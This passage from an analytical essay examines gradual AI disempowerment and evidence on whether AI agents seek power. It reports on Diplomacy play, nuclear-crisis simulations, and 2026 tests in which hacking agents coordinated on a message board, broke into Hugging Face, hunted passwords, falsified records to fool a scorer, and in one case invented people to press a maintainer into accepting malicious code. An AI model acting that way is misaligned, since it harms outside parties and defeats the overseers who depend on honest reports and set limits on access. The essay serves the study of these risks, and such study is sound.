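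People might try to use one of these institutions to repair another. If the government gave everyone an income from AI profits, for example, they could keep buying what they needed. But they would then depend on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. They describe two outcomes, neither of which requires an AI system to plot against anyone. In the milder one, people live comfortably but have little influence. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

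A related essay, *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, makes the more optimistic assumptions that AI systems are somewhat kind, that good defences stop any one of them from racing ahead, and that Earth is a protected zone. It still guesses that most biological humans would die or die out within 10 to 80 years, and considers 80 very unrealistic. It argues that because AI systems can copy and modify themselves, natural selection will leave those most eager to acquire resources with more of them. If such a group began with 1% of all resources and grew by 20% a year while the rest grew by 10%, it would own half after about 53 years.

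How much influence people lose depends on whether the losses stop. If they gave up 2% of what remained every year, they would have half left after 34 years and about 13% after a century. But if they gave up 10% once, in exchange for the benefits of AI, and then used trustworthy systems to protect the rest, they would keep 90%. Customers would also have a reason to prefer AI systems that took no power, if someone knew how to build them.

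### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the sociological objection that this picture leaves out people's resistance. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that would slow it down. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may be better at organising than earlier ones, since many are highly skilled professionals.

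He imagines conflict between two hostile groups, people whose living depends on AI and people it has displaced, which could make a gradual change abrupt. In one of the futures he describes, change is gradual for a long time until a revolt or revolution interrupts it, seemingly without warning.

The revolt might even come before superhuman AI does. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in society that people cause because they expect such AI, whether or not it has arrived. The break could stop AI development. It could also fail, and governments might then use the unrest to justify more AI surveillance.

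Jedlička's criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss revolt. They think AI could help governments predict and suppress unrest, and could replace soldiers who might refuse orders. The timing of resistance therefore matters, because it works by withholding labor or obedience that those in power still need. A general strike works when employers need workers, and Nicolae Ceaușescu fell because he relied on an army that stopped shooting protesters. If people resist only after AI systems have taken over those jobs, they may have little effect.

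Organised resistance can fail, as it did for the Luddites. The British government sent thousands of troops against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. Jedlička is probably right that the change would be less smooth than Kulveit and colleagues describe, but the outcome could still be the same.

### Can people learn from each failure?

Whether gradual change is safer depends a lot on whether people could correct their mistakes along the way. The commenter who compared AI systems with genetically enhanced people thinks they could. On this view, companies release imperfect systems, see what goes wrong and fix it in the next version, so developers don't have to get any single system right on the first try.

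The commenter's example is Sydney, the name that Microsoft's Bing chatbot used for itself in early 2023, when it became hostile and manipulative towards some users. Microsoft restricted it, and nobody lost control of anything important. But Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney as a problem that spread. Conversations with it went viral and ended up in the training data of later models. Even models from other companies would then behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Developers now usually adjust their models to prevent this, which manages the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

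Learning from failure works only if people notice each failure, survive it and respond before the next system arrives. The lessons also have to apply to more capable systems. If each of twenty generations of AI carried a 2% risk of a failure that people couldn't undo, the total risk would be about 33%. If people learnt enough to halve the risk with every generation, the total would be only about 4%.

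Defenders of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reply that even if progress is gradual, some system will be the first that people couldn't stop if it turned against them, so they still need to get that one right. A weaker system's failed takeover would teach people something, but they would still have no experience with one strong enough to succeed. Weaker systems may also behave well partly because they have no chance of winning.

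This reply assumes that AI systems will eventually become stronger than everything people can use to contain them. Smooth progress would carry a system past any fixed level of defense, but defenses may improve too. If defenders have AI systems that are nearly as capable and much more numerous, each new system might face stronger opposition than the last, and none would ever be unstoppable. This requires most of the defending systems to be trustworthy, or at least unable to coordinate with an attacking system.

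People could also pass the point of no return without noticing, as a participant mentioned in the first section worried. That participant pointed out that people already argue against restricting AI because so much of the stock market depends on it, which wasn't true five years earlier. The worry is justified only if going back gets harder each year and no alarming event makes people try. Trial and error offers little protection, because every AI system may be doing exactly what its users asked.

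One reader of the essay on smooth takeoff favours muddling through, though not as a guarantee of a good outcome. The reader fears that planning further ahead than we can see would make things worse. Someone who saw an early steam engine in 1712 might have guessed that it would one day power mills and ships, but couldn't have planned for everything that followed. This is a reasonable argument for modest plans, but muddling through still requires people to notice when something has gone wrong.

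Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurements that might help governments notice that they are nearing the point of no return. Governments could track labour's share of the economy, AI's share, how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. But nobody knows what value of any of these would mark that point. A government would have to act on a guess, possibly while the economy was booming and most voters saw no reason to stop.

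## Do today's AI systems take power the way people do?

Researchers can now observe what AI agents do when they have a chance to gain extra access to computers and accounts. As with people, it is hard to tell whether an agent holds back because it is constrained or because it doesn't want more access. An agent that doesn't use a stolen password may be unable to, may expect a monitor to catch it, or may have no interest in what the password opens. Human history is a better guide to AI agents the more they behave like people, and the way developers train them gives reasons to expect both similarities and differences.

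### Human text and rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. To predict what a frightened witness or an ambitious minister would say next, the model has to learn a good deal about how such people think. Developers then train it to write as one particular character, a helpful assistant. The model may also acquire human habits that nobody asked for, such as loyalty to colleagues or ambition. It may even acquire too much ambition, because historians and novelists write far more about conquerors than about officials content with the power they have.

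Most developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for completing tasks, whether or not a person would have completed them that way. They often add a penalty for straying too far from the model's earlier behaviour. With that penalty, the best possible policy has a simple form:

new probability of an action ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and the probabilities are rescaled so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model starts out breaking the rules 1% of the time, and completing the task earns a reward of 1. If the permitted route also works, both routes earn the same reward and rule-breaking stays at 1%. If only the forbidden route works, rule-breaking rises to about 3% when β is 1 and to 60% when β is 0.2. (The numbers are invented, and real training only approximates the formula.)

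So reinforcement learning can turn something people do occasionally into a model's usual response, especially on tasks with no honest solution. The behaviour would still look human because it came from human text, but human history would be a poor guide to how often models do it.

### Imitating people

The best-known attempt to build a model that behaves like a person is Centaur, by Marcel Binz and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024; final version in *Nature*, 2025). They took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), Centaur was better than models psychologists had designed for particular tasks at predicting the choices of people who were not in its training data. It also worked on tasks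 that were not in that data.

That is an impressive result, but accurate prediction doesn't require a human-like mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) warns that hidden regularities in the dataset may account for some of Centaur's success. For example, if most people in an experiment repeat their previous choice, a model can score well by assuming that everyone will. Another group had a language model write short programs describing how people make choices. The programs matched or beat Centaur without any further training on human data, though there is no reason to think they want what people want.

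Binz and colleagues also rewarded Centaur for matching people, while companies reward their agents for finishing work. The people in those experiments were mostly playing simple games for small stakes, so we would learn little from even a perfect imitation of them about what an agent would do with a chance to gain power.

### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy comes closer. Seven players each run a European power before the First World War, and the first to control 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Players negotiate, then reveal their moves at the same time. Nothing binds them to their promises, so they face the commitment problem.

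Bakhtin and colleagues, at Meta, trained a system called Diplodocus to play a version of Diplomacy without talking. They used reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from human play, much like the one in the formula above. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus scored higher on average than everyone else who played more than two games.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that even with that penalty, the system repeatedly found strategies that experienced players usually avoid. In the early game, it played Germany, traditionally an army power, mainly as a naval power. It also abandoned territory that people would consider vital so it could push into places it could defend better. An agent that simply wanted land would presumably have held on to both areas, so the departure from human play seems to have come more from skill at winning than from greed.

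Language models that negotiate in words are less impressive. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that most of them lacked the flexibility of skilled human negotiators, and that OpenAI's o1 did considerably worse when it could negotiate. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the instructions, without retraining, made cooperative models adversarial. If a model's cooperation depends that much on its instructions, it is hard to identify the model's own preferences.

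*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes two games in which a model called Kimi-K2 treated weaker and stronger opponents differently. Playing France, it ordered a weaker model playing Italy to pull its armies back and offered peace in return. Italy complied, and France invaded anyway. In the other game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against a stronger model, gave in to similar demands, and was eliminated. Many human rulers have likewise been bold with weak neighbours and meek with strong ones, as the constraint explanation predicts. But these are two examples from a game whose rules reward taking territory, and they don't show how often Kimi-K2 behaves this way.

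### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put models in charge of nuclear-armed states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated crises against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, a model announced what it would do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

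Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation randomly escalated some moves to represent accidents. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing badly.

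The models look much more aggressive than real governments, which have been through many crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon. But Payne's simulations had no human players, and people might also be reckless in a game where nobody dies. He cites a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises another study, in which five models went through a simulated 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions. All five escalated at first, and none backed down over the course of a simulation.

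Payne's instructions may have encouraged some of this. He described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and willing to take risks, and told the rising power in one scenario that its opportunity might not come again. Payne finds reasoning about a closing window of opportunity in every game of that type and counts it as support for theories of how rising powers behave, but the models may partly have been repeating what he had told them.

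In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne can't be sure that they caused the change. Still, someone who had watched only the open-ended games would have wrongly thought GPT-5.2 was restrained by nature, much as someone who knew only Leopold II's reign in Belgium would have misjudged him.

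### When extra access was within reach

Games tell players to compete for power. In July 2026, agents in two tests of hacking skill took access that nobody had offered them.

One of these tests led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened and published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and break into a practice program through one specified weakness. The test designers estimated that 30 to 40% of these exercises had no permitted solution.

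Agents stuck on impossible exercises started looking for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another on an internal OpenAI system. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Just over two days after one agent set up the main message board, another found a way to extract files from Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about a fifth to more than 90%. Nobody retrained the models during those days, so their underlying abilities stayed the same, although the agents built and shared tools. In terms of the three speeds, the agents gained a great deal of access with little change in their own ability.

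In the other test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave seven models the same kind of hacking challenge in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this the clearest case it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive.

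AISI's counts imply very different rates for different models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These rates are rough. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. Finding no cases in the other models' 44 runs also doesn't rule out a low rate. If their true rate were 6%, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing none.

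Neither test resembled ordinary use. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. At OpenAI, about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that the company never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters against hacking switched off. The rates from these tests therefore don't show how often a model would do such things while booking flights or fixing a website.

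### What the agents wanted the access for

Wijk and colleagues examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The aims they mentioned included getting information about the scorer, the program that would decide whether they had passed (97 agents), finding solutions or records of other attempts (89), gaining wider access to infrastructure or passwords (66), and helping other agents (21). The categories overlap, and the investigators didn't have time to check them closely. They judged the main motive to be understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

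Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers to all their exercises. But they thought the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

An agent that wanted power in general would probably not have put so much effort into learning about a scorer. The 66 agents that wanted wider access are closer to what people fear, since passwords and servers are a form of power. Agents working on hundreds of different exercises wanted the same passwords, which looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. This supports what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents will pursue useful things, but not the much stronger claim that they will pursue power until humanity has none.

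Some evidence suggests that the agents stopped seeking access when it was no longer useful. The agent that organised much of the cheating had sent others to look for a hoped-for connection between Hugging Face's servers and its own exercise. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. But an outside process appears to have shut down a large share of the agents early on 12 July, so nobody knows whether the rest would have stopped. Some of those still running obtained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system on 13 July, and the investigators don't know what they used it for, if anything.

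AISI also thinks its agents acted as they did to finish the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led an agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. None of them tried to break out of AISI's test environment, though they had less reason to because they already had internet access.

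An agent without a lasting drive for power may still be dangerous for a long time. If it wants access to complete a task that takes a year, it has a reason to keep that access for a year. Cotra, speaking for herself, has argued that another jump of this size in scale, cooperation and ambition could lead agents to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company and recruit later, more capable models to it. That is a forecast, and the agents in July made little effort to hide from people. But such behavior would follow naturally if companies gave similar agents much longer tasks.

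### Fellow conspirators

The July attack also bears on whether copies of an AI system would act together. Each agent had its own exercise and would pass or fail alone, so it had little to gain from helping the others, but most helped anyway. Agents close to the end of their runs passed their notes to others, and some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances so that the rest could learn something. The main organiser sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it.

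This is probably more cooperation than Barnett would have predicted, but it has two less dramatic explanations. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain settings, according to one of its researchers, and they may have treated requests on the message board as instructions. Many of the volunteers also thought they had already failed, so they had little to lose. The cooperation was also far from perfect. Agents overwrote one another's work and argued about it, and one accidentally posted under another's name. Another dropped a planned experiment to avoid risking its own exercise.

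Human conspiracies tend to leak. In 1605 about a dozen men planned to blow up the English Parliament, and somebody sent a lord an anonymous letter telling him to stay away. About 700 agents took part in the July attack, and the investigators found none that warned a human. Between three and six considered reporting something, but they decided it wasn't their job or couldn't see how to do it. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, yet the investigators describe only one that refused to take any part in it. Another vetoed a plan to email a real person, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. A company should not count on some of its agents to inform on the others, though it could at least give them an easy way to do so.

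The agents also worked hard to falsify records of their actions. At least 7% of the transcripts contained small, obvious tests of this. In a short summary, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, because they were trying to fool the automated scorer. That is mildly reassuring about their motives, but a falsified record would mislead a human reader just as well.

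All of this evidence is also weaker because the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model had taken part in the attack, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators caught it making several errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### Unable or unwilling?

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. Agents that had the opportunity rarely held back, as the constraint explanation predicts. The 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of all the agents if OpenAI launched at least 20,000, but most of the others probably never found the board. Their absence from the attack therefore doesn't show that they would have refused to join. The agents on the board weren't a fair sample either. Many had found it because they were already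 looking for a way to cheat, just as most presidents reach office because they were already looking for power.

AISI's results are similarly ambiguous. The five models that never broke the rules may have been less willing than Mythos 5, or less able to think of a way to do it. If they were less able, their next versions may behave more like Mythos 5.

Better experiments could distinguish between the two explanations. Testers would give the same agent the same task many times with extra access available, changing one condition at a time. They could vary whether the extra access helps with the task, whether the permitted route works, and whether the agent has reason to think someone is watching.

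| What testers might find | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The agent leaves access alone until guards are weaker or it thinks nobody is watching. | Constraint was holding it back. |
| A capable agent leaves useful, unguarded access alone, even if it fails the task as a result. | It prefers not to take access this way. |
| The agent takes access for a task and gives it up afterwards. | It wants the access only for the task. |
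| The agent takes access that no task requires, and keeps it. | It may have a lasting drive for power. |

The July evidence best fits the constraint explanation for the models most involved, since they took access once they could reach it and their own objections seldom stopped them. It also suggests they sought access mainly for their tasks. There is also some evidence of preference. GPT-5.6 Sol is a capable hacker, yet it stayed within the rules in 34 of its 35 runs at AISI with the internet open and its filters off. But nobody knows how many of those runs gave it a good reason to break the rules.

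An experiment like this is hard to run well because the agent may realise it is being tested. AISI could not tell when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people and when they thought the situation was fictional. The experiment may therefore overstate the danger if an agent breaks rules because it believes nothing is real, or understate it if an agent obeys them because it suspects a test.

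Testers would also need a lot of runs. If an agent took forbidden access 1% of the time, they would have about a 5% chance of seeing no cases in 300 runs. If the rate were one in 10,000, they would almost certainly see none in a test of that size, but a company that gave its agents a million tasks a week could expect about 100 cases a week.
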